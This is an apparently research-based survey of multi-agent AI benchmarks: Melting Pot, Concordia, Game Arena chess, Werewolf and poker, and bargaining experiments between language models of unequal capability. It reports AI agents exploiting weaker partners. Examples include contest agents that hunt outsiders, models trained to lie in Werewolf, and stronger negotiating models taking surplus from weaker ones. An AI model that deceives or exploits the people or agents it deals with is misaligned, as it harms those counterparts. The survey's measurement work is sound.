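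The prompt in the mixed and scripted games said that the group "must" reach the target and didn't state players' individual goals, so players may have reasonably read the task as calling for some generosity. But in a separate self-play test where models were told that only their own payoff mattered, Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37 units on average. The study covers one game and one model per company, so it is weak evidence of how each company's strongest model would behave.

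### When good cooperation hides exploitation

Players in Hanabi and Overcooked share one score, so one cannot gain while another loses. The stubborn Overcooked agents therefore lowered their own score when they blocked people, but in bargaining an agent can gain from the same stubbornness.

Suppose that in the desk sale from the background section, a flexible agent settles at $80 with a copy of itself but gives in to a firm agent, which insists on $95 as the seller and $65 as the buyer.

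| Seller | Buyer | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Firm | Flexible | $95 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| Flexible | Firm | $65 | $5 | $35 | $40 |
| Firm | Firm | No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The flexible agent scores perfectly on combined gain with every partner, but it gets $15 less than an even split whenever it meets the firm one. Researchers can detect this only if they record each side's gain separately and include firm partners. A test with only flexible partners doesn't measure how much a firm one could take.

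*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes difficult scripted teammates, which may withhold a key fact or push for an unsafe shortcut. In conflicts, a model gets full marks if the team ends up with the best possible deal, half marks if the model refuses to back down but no such deal follows, and no marks if it gives in. The benchmark counts only tasks that the model can complete alone, so a low score reflects how it deals with the teammate rather than a general lack of ability. But a model that resists these scripted teammates could still lose heavily to an exploiter, which learns the weaknesses of its particular target.

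## Melting Pot and Concordia as benchmark suites

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, is a collection of small computer games for testing agents with partners they have never met. Unlike Hanabi and Overcooked, most of its games give each player a separate score, so one can gain while another loses. Concordia is a text-based counterpart for agents built on language models. Both suites are meant to measure cooperation, but an agent can also raise its Melting Pot score by taking advantage of others.

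### How an agent gets its score

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) call each game world, with its map, objects and rules, a substrate. A scenario adds a background population of pre-trained agents, which fill some of the places. The agents under test, called the focal population, fill the rest. They can train in the substrate without limit, but never with the background agents. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

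The designers train many background agents with artificial rewards, for example for defecting, to give them a particular character. For more complicated behaviour, they combine several learned habits with simple code. One agent built this way cleans a river only when other players are cleaning it.

In a resident scenario, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents join. In a visitor scenario, a few focal agents join a larger background group and have to work out its conventions. The 2021 version also includes a universalisation test, in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent. An agent that relies on others to do the unpleasant work fails this test.

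The raw result is the average number of points per focal agent. The background agents' points don't count. To make scenarios comparable, Leibo and colleagues rescale this average:

score = (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result),

where the best and worst results come from all the agents they tested. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an exploiter trained in that very scenario. In one scenario, a single agent joins seven cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma game. An agent trained with a standard method called A3C averaged 30.9 points, the exploiter 55.7 and the random agent 1.9. The A3C agent's score is therefore 29.0/53.8, or 0.54.

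### Cleaning a river with free riders

The substrate Clean Up has seven players, an orchard and a river. Players earn points by eating apples. Pollution builds up steadily in the river, and apples grow more and more slowly until they stop growing. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather eat while the others clean.

In one resident scenario, four focal agents play with three free riders, who eat apples and never clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal agents should clean at the same time. Apples then grow so fast that the free riders can't eat them all before the cleaners get back.

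The table shows average points per focal agent in Leibo and colleagues' tests of V-MPO, another learning method. The selfish version learned to maximise its own points, and the prosocial version learned to maximise the group's average.

| Situation | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agents only | 0.0 | 188.6 | |
| Four focal agents, three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
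| Six focal agents, one player who cleans if another does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
| Three focal agents, four altruists who mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |

The selfish agents earned nothing on their own or with free riders, presumably because nobody cleaned enough for apples to grow. The prosocial agents kept some apples growing despite the free riders, but earned 85% less than they did among themselves. Their 28.4 was still the best result in that scenario, so rescaling turns it into a perfect score of 1. A reader who sees only that score can't tell how much the free riders reduced the agents' earnings.

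In the last row, the exploiter earned 722.6 points while the altruists did the cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the altruists rarely eat apples themselves. Visitors who eat instead of cleaning therefore maximise the group's total score, and the altruists lose very little, even though the result looks like exploitation.

### Selfish and prosocial agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, gains from defecting come at another player's expense. Eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" items. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the dilemma, and the items they hold determine their moves. For example, a player with three "defect" items and one "cooperate" item plays a mix of three-quarters defection and one-quarter cooperation.

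The table shows average points per focal agent for selfish and prosocial agents trained with A3C, and the scores calculated with the formula above.

| Situation | Selfish, points | Prosocial, points | Selfish, score | Prosocial, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agents only | 7.1 | 20.0 | | |
| Six focal agents, two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Six focal agents, two cooperators | 10.7 | 13.7 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
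| One focal agent, seven cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| One focal agent, seven who retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

The prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones when each type played only with its own kind. When two defectors joined, the prosocial agents' average fell from 20.0 to 6.3, while the selfish agents' average barely changed. Leibo and colleagues say prosocial agents failed similarly in two other games because they had learned only to cooperate during self-play, which left them open to defectors.

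The selfish agent's largest leads came when it was a lone visitor. Leibo and colleagues write of the scenario with seven cooperators that "the objective of a rational focal visitor is to exploit them". An agent that doesn't exploit them loses points. But this can't fully explain why the prosocial agent scored only 5.7 points, because it had earned 20.0 by cooperating with its own group. It may also have relied on habits that strangers didn't share.

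Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones overall in both the 2021 and 2022 tests. Clean Up was an exception both times, and in 2022 prosocial agents also did best in several other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent would have to flexibly balance self-interest and concern for others to do well across the suite.

The ranking of learning methods was less stable. In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average, followed by OPRE, a method designed for games with several players, and then A3C. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a reward-rescaling component they had added to A3C, which V-MPO already had. The scenarios had also changed, and they had not tuned the methods carefully. These averages are therefore weak evidence that one method produces more socially capable agents than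 another.

### What won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest to maximise the focal score, which attracted more than 600 participants. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios in four substrates, and the organisers then tested 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios. They rescaled results between the worst and best baseline agents from 2022, so a score above 1 meant beating the best baseline. Eight of the 23 teams did so.

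The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules rather than a learning agent. In Territory: Rooms, where nine players claim walls for points, the winning team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour who didn't perform the sequence as an outsider, then hunted it and took over its walls. Another top team's agents also used their opening moves to recognise one another. Trivedi and colleagues describe a game in which two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

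In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up to identify their own group. They then started cleaning so that a reciprocating background agent would join in, and switched to eating apples while it kept cleaning. Trivedi and colleagues don't think this is necessarily antisocial.

Among the top 12 teams, those with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially when they used hand-written rules. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not accounted for hand-written rules. They concluded that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged this behaviour better than the focal score alone.

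The top two teams had also excelled in a few substrates and done very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues say that ranking teams within each substrate would have prevented this. They also suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

They then checked how well a team's average predicts its score in a particular scenario. For eight teams, they set aside a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on each team's average were typically off by about 0.20. The error was about 0.11 for a statistical model that also used the substrate and whether the scenario called for skills such as defence. The average therefore leaves out much of what determines how a team will do with a particular group of partners.

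*Beyond the high score* (2025) develops this approach by using the contest data to profile each entry's cooperative abilities. Such a profile could distinguish an agent that defends itself well from one that scores well for other reasons, although it is still based on focal returns.

### Results that leave out the unfamiliar partners

Two papers that report Melting Pot results may not have tested the same thing. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, leaves out the test scenarios and adds all players' rewards together, which makes the games fully cooperative. Its results measure how well agents learn to work as a team but don't show how they would behave with agents they hadn't trained with.

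*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six substrates and places the learning agents among teammates with pre-trained policies. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses four environments. The researchers chose three where earlier methods had scored most alike and one where the scores had differed greatly. Readers can't rank agents across papers by their average scores when the selections differ this much.

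### Concordia

Concordia runs the same kind of test in ordinary language. Agents write what they want to say or do, and a program called the Game Master decides what happens next and calculates the scores. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest with five environments: Pub Coordination, Haggling, State Formation, Labor Collective Action and Reality Show. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors. Their partners followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do.

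Participants submitted only scaffolding, the code that stores a language model's memories, does calculations and prepares what the model reads. This stopped teams with larger budgets from winning by using a more powerful model, but it also means the contest can't show whether more capable models exploit weaker ones. To find out, researchers could run the same scaffolding with different models and compare what each side gains.

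According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, participants had a development phase of about six weeks, when they could test their agents on public scenarios but not on the hidden ones used for the final evaluation. The organisers ranked the entries by Elo in the hidden scenarios, then had the top five play one another to determine the winner. This last step tested the finalists against other participants' agents as well as the organisers' background agents.

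In Smith and colleagues' protocol, unlike in Melting Pot, an agent's score depends on the proportion of players who cooperate with one another. The designers decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative, and they choose scenarios in which an agent can achieve its own goals only by finding gains for both sides. This approach avoids having to decide whether a point is worth as much to one player as to another, a problem that also came up in choosing a fairness baseline.

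But the proportion of players who cooperate doesn't show how they divided the gains. If any agreement counts as cooperation, the desk sale from the background section gets the same score at $95 as at $80, the price that splits the gains evenly, and an agent that always gives in could score well.

Smith and colleagues found that some agents had moderate success in negotiation. The agents did much worse in complex situations where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. These weaknesses matter for exploitation because a group that can't enforce its norms has little protection against free riders. But Smith and colleagues treat them as gaps in the ability to cooperate, and the contest didn't measure how much a stronger agent could gain from them.

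### Reporting both sides' returns

A focal average reflects an agent's skill at the game, its ability to cooperate and its resistance to defectors, but it also rises when the agent gains at its partners' expense. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggested recording the background agents' average return as a secondary measure. In this invented example, a newcomer joins an established group. The first row shows the result when the newcomer is an ordinary member of the background population.

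| Newcomer | Newcomer's points | Others' average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary background agent | 20 | 20 |
| K | 30 | 25 |
| L | 30 | 15 |
| M | 12 | 25 |

K and L have the same focal return, but K leaves the others better off and L leaves them worse off. M gets less than an ordinary newcomer while the others get more, so the others may be exploiting M. If researchers report only the focal return, K and L look equally good, and M looks merely weak.

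The first row is needed because background agents can have low returns whoever joins them. The altruists in Clean Up would look like victims if researchers reported only how few apples they ate. Even with this comparison, L may have gained less than the others lost, since a player in Territory: Rooms can permanently destroy walls so that nobody can use them. K may still have exploited its partners if it created a large gain and kept most of it, as the seller's agent did with the buyer who owned a van.

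Leibo and colleagues tried the measure on their own agents in visitor and evenly mixed scenarios, leaving out zero-sum games. Background agents earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were games such as Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned to do their share of the work.

An average can also hide harm to a single agent, so Leibo and colleagues measured how equally the background agents' earnings were distributed. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, prosocial visitors greatly increased the background agents' average return but made their earnings slightly less equal, probably because only some of the background agents found a prosocial visitor to pair up with or exploit.

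The designers keep the focal return as the main measure because it is easy to interpret and works in every game. The total return for all players, by contrast, is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it can't distinguish good agents from bad ones there. This justifies having one common measure, but not leaving out the others. Every test already produces the background returns, so reporting them would take very little extra work.

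### Reference agents, fixed partners and simple worlds

Rescaling can make poor results look good, as it did with the free riders in Clean Up. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent got a high score, although none had learned to cooperate. In 16 scenarios of the 2022 version, the exploiter at first did no better than random play, and Agapiou and colleagues trained a stronger one for only five of them. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it kept out of the way of its competent partners. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn readers about the affected scores. Leibo and colleagues published raw points alongside the scores, which lets readers check for themselves.

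The background agents don't learn during a test, so a high score shows only that these particular unfamiliar agents did little harm to the agent being tested. It is no evidence that the agent could withstand an exploiter. However, fixed partners make results comparable between research groups. Leibo and colleagues also expect the suite to improve as researchers add background agents trained with better methods.

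The worlds are also very simple. Agents see a limited area around them, drawn as small coloured squares, and no game involves conversation. Trivedi and colleagues partly attribute the success of hand-written rules to how easy the games are to understand, and think learning agents might do better in more complicated ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the games lacked language but saw no reason why others couldn't add it. In defence of simplicity, agents practise in each world before the test, so failures with strangers are more likely to come from the strangers' behaviour than from an unfamiliar map. But a prosocial agent's losses to defectors in these games are weak evidence about how a language model would do in a negotiation.

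## Tournaments between language models

Melting Pot and Concordia place agents among partners that the designers chose. In a tournament, language models from different companies play one another, so the results can show whether models that rank higher in general also win more often. Newer generations of the leading models seem to play better than older ones. Among smaller models, size poorly predicts which model wins, and many published rankings are based on too few games to rank similar models reliably.

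### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, launched Game Arena in August 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes two formats for Game Arena's first game, chess. Eight models played a knockout exhibition, while the official ranking came from a round robin with more than a hundred matches planned for each pair.

The first published ranking used at least 40 matches per pair, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models played from text alone, without tools or help checking whether moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition and had an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of xAI's Grok at 1395. By the Elo formula, o3 should score about 84% against Grok. Specialised chess programs need a rating of about 3000 to enter their main championship, so despite their broad abilities, the language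 models were not strong chess players by that standard.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two more games in February, Werewolf and poker. In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the werewolves hidden among them through conversation alone. Models play on both sides, so they have to lie as well as detect lies. The poker is two-player no-limit hold'em, and the top eight models on its leaderboard also played a three-day knockout.

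Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. In chess they were well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation, which suggests that general progress carries over to chess. Leading two such different games also suggests some shared ability, although Google made both models and co-runs the platform. The games' code is public, so outsiders can check it.

Two named models per game are too few to calculate a rank correlation between the games or with a general capability index. The rankings date from early 2026 and leave out every model released since.

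Chess uses Elo ratings, but Werewolf uses an equilibrium rating. As an earlier section explained, equilibrium ratings can ignore results against weak opponents. A high Werewolf rating may therefore be poor evidence of how thoroughly a model would deceive a much weaker one.

Broader evidence suggests that general ability helps. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analyses about 38,000 matches in 30 games, played by 57 models and by humans. It estimates a few underlying skills from the results, and these can help predict performance on other tasks, such as mathematical problems. It also separates how often a model avoids timeouts and repeated invalid moves from how often it wins the games it completes. This matters because a more capable model could rank higher merely by forfeiting less often, without being better at outwitting its opponents.

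Training on a game can also make up for a model's small size. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for chess came close to the performance of much larger reasoning models. None of the 13 language models tested beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

### Ten open-weight models in five games

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, ran a more controlled comparison of ten open-weight models from the Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Every pairing played each of five games 300 times, with one round per run. The study included no frontier models, so its results may not hold for the strongest systems.

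The table shows average scores on a scale from 0, the lowest possible result in that game, to 100, the highest. The last column gives the number of other models whose 95% confidence intervals overlap with the leader's.

| Game | Highest score | Lowest score | Models overlapping with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Granite 4.1 3B, 87.5 | Granite 4.1 8B, 69.6 | 1 |
| Colonel Blotto | Granite 4.1 3B, 50.6 | Ministral 3 3B, 48.5 | 5 |
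| Cournot duopoly | Llama 3.3 70B, 48.9 | Granite 4.1 8B, 7.8 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Qwen3.5 35B, 77.2 | Mistral Small 3.2 24B, 56.1 | 6 |
| Vickrey auction | Granite 4.1 3B, 74.3 | Granite 4.1 30B, 69.4 | 2 |

Across all five games, the correlation between model size and score was only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.66 in the Cournot game, 0.24 in Colonel Blotto and 0.12 in Stag Hunt. Rank correlations calculated from the published scores were slightly negative in Chicken (−0.24) and the Vickrey auction (−0.30).

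Models that did well in one game also did not reliably do well in another. In Colonel Blotto, nearly all the models spread their troops evenly and scored about 50. For each pair of the other four games, the rank correlation between the ten models' scores was between −0.30 and 0.36. With only ten models, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results are consistent with no relationship.

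A very small model, Granite 4.1 3B, came first in the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an item is worth $50 to a bidder, bidding $60 risks paying more than $50, and bidding $40 risks missing a profitable purchase. The best strategy is therefore to bid exactly $50, whatever the others do. Granite always bid its true value. Its lead over the 70-billion-parameter Llama is within the margin of error, but it clearly beat the models with 24, 30 and 35 billion parameters. A bidder who knows to bid the true value needs no further strategic skill, and opponents cannot make that bidder lose money.

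The Cournot game gives an aggressive player more to gain. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is $12 minus $1 for each unit the two firms produce, and production is free. If both firms produce 3 units, the price is $6 and each earns $18. If one firm raises its output to 4.5 while the other stays at 3, the price drops to $4.50, and the aggressive firm earns $20.25 while the restrained one earns $13.50.

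Most Granite and Mistral models held back their output in this way, while the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively. So in the game where size mattered most, a player could also profit from another's restraint. But the difference between model families was at least as striking as the effect of size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.4, three times as much as Granite 4.1 30B, which scored 13.2. Liang and Xu similarly found that a model's maker is a better predictor of who captures value than its capability rank.

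### How many games a ranking needs

With few games, luck can easily produce a convincing ranking. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models at Werewolf from ten matches per pair. If two models are equally good, one of them will still win at least seven of their ten matches about 34% of the time. Each model's overall rating is more reliable than the result between any one pair, because it also uses matches against the other five models, but models with close ratings could still be ranked in the wrong order.

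A standard formula gives the number of games needed to tell two players apart:

n = (2.8 × s / g)².

Here g is the true average gap between the two players, and s is the standard deviation of the gap from game to game. With n games, a test that wrongly finds a difference between equal players 5% of the time will detect a gap of g 80% of the time.

For games without draws, s is about 0.5 and g is the distance between the better player's win rate and 50%. Detecting a 64% win rate, a gap of 100 Elo points, takes about 100 games, and detecting a 55% win rate takes almost 800. The hundred-plus chess matches that Game Arena plans for each pair are therefore enough to separate models that differ clearly in strength, but direct results alone won't separate close rivals.

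Mammadli and colleagues found that games need far more repetition than ordinary benchmarks, where repeating a question about five times is often enough to stabilise a score. The share of differences they could detect levelled off only after about 150 runs per pairing, and in some games they detected none even with 300. They needed 20 runs in the Cournot game to put 95% of pairs in the same order as the full set of runs did, but 200 in Colonel Blotto, where the models barely differed.

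More runs can't remove all the uncertainty, because the gap between two models also depends on whom they play. In the formula that Mammadli and colleagues use, the smallest detectable gap is

2.8 × √[(ω² + σ(A)²/K + σ(B)²/K) / M],

where K is the number of runs against each opponent and M is the number of opponents. The σ terms measure how much each model's results vary from run to run, and ω how much the gap between them varies from opponent to opponent. As K grows, the σ terms disappear but ω remains. If ω is 10 points and there are eight opponents, a gap smaller than about 10 points stays undetectable however many runs the researchers pay for. They would have to add opponents instead.

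*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system for ten games that schedules more matches between models whose order is still uncertain and fewer between those whose order is already clear, which saved about 62% of the matches. The leaderboard gives each game equal weight, so quick games that produce many results can't dominate it, and includes a margin of error for the ratings.

### Poker Arena

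Poker needs especially large samples because a single hand can decide a session. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven frontier models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands (1,000 hands in all). Every model started each session with $1,000 in chips, and the forced bets rose every five hands.

| Model | Total winnings | 95% interval | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +$15,730 | +$6,720 to +$26,351 | 14 |
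| Grok 4 | +$3,705 | −$2,623 to +$9,957 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$937 | −$6,141 to +$4,398 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −$1,060 | −$7,730 to +$5,945 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −$2,095 | −$7,240 to +$3,205 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | −$2,785 | −$8,028 to +$2,701 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$12,558 | −$18,206 to −$6,693 | 3 |

Only Claude's gains and Kimi's losses clearly differ from breaking even. Claude won $3,475 in one session, more than a fifth of its total, but only $75 in its median session. Gemini's predecessor led in chess and Werewolf. Gemini finished fifth here, but its interval overlaps with those of the four models around it.

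The published results for each session allow a calculation with the formula above. Claude won an average of $240 more per session than Grok, and the standard deviation of this gap was $889. If $240 is the true gap, separating the two reliably would take

(2.8 × 889 / 240)² ≈ 107 sessions,

or about 2,100 hands, twice as many as they played. On the actual 50 sessions, even the difference between first and second place falls just short of statistical significance.

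DeepSeek and Qwen, the top and bottom of the middle four, were only $37 per session apart, with a standard deviation of $538. Separating them would take about 1,660 sessions, or 33,000 hands, so the order within that group is almost meaningless.

Other poker tests reduce this problem in different ways. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* has 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, or nearly 12,000 hands per model if they all play equally often. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests models against a program that plays close to equilibrium. Its statistical method removes much of the luck from the results without biasing them, so it needs only a tenth as many hands. Even if the same reduction were possible at Poker Arena's seven-player table, distinguishing DeepSeek from Qwen would take over three times as many hands as the models played.

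### What a nine-part profile adds

Singla and colleagues also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of play: bet sizing, bluffing, reading opponents, composure after losses, adaptability, predictions, variety of actions, factual accuracy and awareness of position at the table. Grok had the highest average score and Claude only the fifth highest. The rank correlation between these averages and chip totals was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with seven models.

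The profile shows differences in style that chip totals do not. GPT-5.4 entered 32% of pots voluntarily, compared with 15% for Gemini. Grok bet or raised more than three times for every call, while Kimi called more often than it bet or raised. Kimi also had the lowest score for bet sizing and played too many weak hands in every position, which could explain its losses. These details would be more useful than Kimi's chip total to an opponent trying to exploit it.

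It is much less clear that the profile ranks the models correctly. The confidence intervals for all seven average scores overlap. Grok's top bluffing score is based on six bluffs, although the method requires 20 for full confidence.

The scoring can also be wrong. Singla and colleagues cite one hand as an example of Kimi hallucinating a flush. But Kimi held the queen and jack of hearts, and three of the four cards on the table were hearts, so it did have a flush.

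### Who wins and who pays

Even with enough games, a ranking shows which players do well in a pool, not how much the strong take from the weak. In the game of Chicken, for example, players dare or swerve, and daring pays off only if the other player swerves. When Mammadli and colleagues had models play it, Granite 4.1 3B never dared and had the highest average score. Granite 4.1 8B dared 96% of the time and had the lowest, because it kept colliding with other players who dared.

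But when these two models played each other, the last-place 8B model nearly always dared and the first-place 3B model always swerved, so the 8B model outscored the 3B model in almost every round. Someone who used the ranking to predict which model would exploit the other would have been wrong.

A model's average score also depends on the other players in the pool. Mammadli and colleagues later added programs that choose a different model to play from round to round. Granite 4.1 3B's average score in Stag Hunt then rose from 74.3 to 85.6, although the model had not changed.

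Total winnings in a poker tournament don't show how much each model won from each opponent. In Poker Arena, the seven models' totals add up to zero, so Claude's $15,730 came from other models, but it could have come mostly from Kimi or from all six. Two-player poker avoids this ambiguity. Provost and colleagues report that their program beat Slumbot, a former competition champion, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. If tournaments published such a figure for every pair of models, readers could check whether the gap between two models in a general ranking predicts how much one loses to the other.

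Those figures would still describe play with a fixed list of moves. The models in the study by Mammadli and colleagues could only choose actions, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out persuasion. Werewolf allows persuasion, but whole teams win or lose, so there is no price or surplus from which to calculate what one model took from another.

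## Bargaining experiments between unequal language models

In simulated negotiations, unlike in Werewolf, researchers set both sides' limits and can calculate how much of the surplus each model took. These studies consistently find that a much weaker model usually gets a worse deal, but their results differ on whether a model's general capability or its developer is the better predictor of who takes the larger share.

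### Haggling over cars, houses and electronics

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and each one bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

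The buyer had one of five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, or 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal exists, so both agents should walk away.

Zhu and colleagues measured bargaining strength by the discount from the retail price. Overall, o3 was the strongest model and GPT-3.5 the weakest. The choice of seller affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by at most 2.6 points across buyers.

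This asymmetry also appears when the opponent is DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, so it probably doesn't only reflect GPT-3.5's weakness as a seller. The table covers 39 sales that all seven pairings completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Average price compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
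| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 shrinks the discount a buyer gets by about 3 points and increases the discount a seller gives by about 11. These are the 2% and 14% losses mentioned in the background section. Zhu and colleagues describe the 14% as lost profit, but it is the fall in the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. If the wholesale cost is 70% of the normal sale price, a 14% lower price removes almost half the profit. The average sale was worth about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the price comparison.

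To test the effect of size, Zhu and colleagues used six versions of Qwen2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better deals in both roles, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1. Differences between companies can't explain this result, since one company made all six. But larger models don't do better in every game. In the one-round games that Mammadli and colleagues ran, the 3-billion-parameter Granite model had a higher average gain than the 8- and 30-billion-parameter Granite models in all five games.

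A model that gets good prices may still earn less in total. As a seller, o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit, the most of any model, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much.

### Losses from broken limits

Weak agents also lost money by breaking their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. The figures were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Bargaining strength did not fully predict these errors. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget only 0.4% of the time, while the much stronger o3 did so 2.7% of the time.

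Buyers exceeded their budgets only in the three settings where the budget was below the retail price. Ordinary shoppers can usually afford what they are bargaining for, so they would probably see fewer of these violations. Some of the 39 shared sales may have broken a limit, in which case part of the gap between strong and weak agents comes from errors rather than hard bargaining.

Sellers sometimes profited from a buyer's error. When given a budget of 120% of the retail price, several of the weaker buyers paid more than that price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the seller raised the price to match.

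Discounts were nearly 9 points larger when buyers had the lowest budgets than when they had the highest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that buyers with plenty to spend settle too early. Some of this difference is automatic, because a buyer with a low budget can buy only at a low price unless it exceeds that budget. Still, an owner who wants a good price has reason not to give the agent a generous budget.

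The study used only models from 2025 or earlier and short, plain instructions. The largest losses come from pairing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5, a much older model, so they don't show how large the losses would be with a small gap in capability.

### Chat ratings as a predictor

Zhu and colleagues identified the strong models by how well those models did in the negotiations being studied. Zhang and colleagues instead used LMArena's chat ratings to test whether a ranking from outside the negotiation predicts its outcome. More than 30 models played over 5,000 games in which they divided items, negotiated a treaty or jointly funded projects. The experiments varied how strongly the agents' interests conflicted, how many agents took part and how many tokens they could use for reasoning.

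As the background section mentioned, both the joint surplus and the amount that stronger agents extracted rose with capability. The weaker side can therefore end up with less even when the surplus grows. Suppose a more capable agent for the seller raises the surplus on the desk sale from $40 to $50 but keeps 70% of it. The buyer then gets $15, compared with $20 from an even split of the original $40. Zhang and colleagues place the change from fair to exploitative play within the range of current leading models, so the problem isn't confined to pairings with obsolete ones.

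The effect of a capability gap depended on the game. Outcomes were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in item division or joint funding. In an earlier version of the study, however, Zhang and colleagues found the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and treaty bargaining. These findings are compatible if stronger agents took more than their fair share of a treaty's benefits but that excess grew little as the gap widened. The findings are a poor basis for treating treaties as safe for weaker agents. In the joint funding game, coordination was the main difficulty because money was scarce.

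When the agents' interests conflicted strongly, more capability sometimes helped and sometimes did not, a relationship Zhang and colleagues describe as non-monotone. This weakens the case for using chat ratings where exploitation is the greatest concern. Early results suggest that a capability advantage can persist in groups of more than two agents and sometimes grow as agents form coalitions.

Giving a model more tokens to reason with did not reliably improve its results. Similarly, when Liang and Xu varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2, more effort led to faster agreements but did not significantly change how the agents divided the surplus. An owner therefore can't count on making up for a weaker agent by paying for more reasoning.

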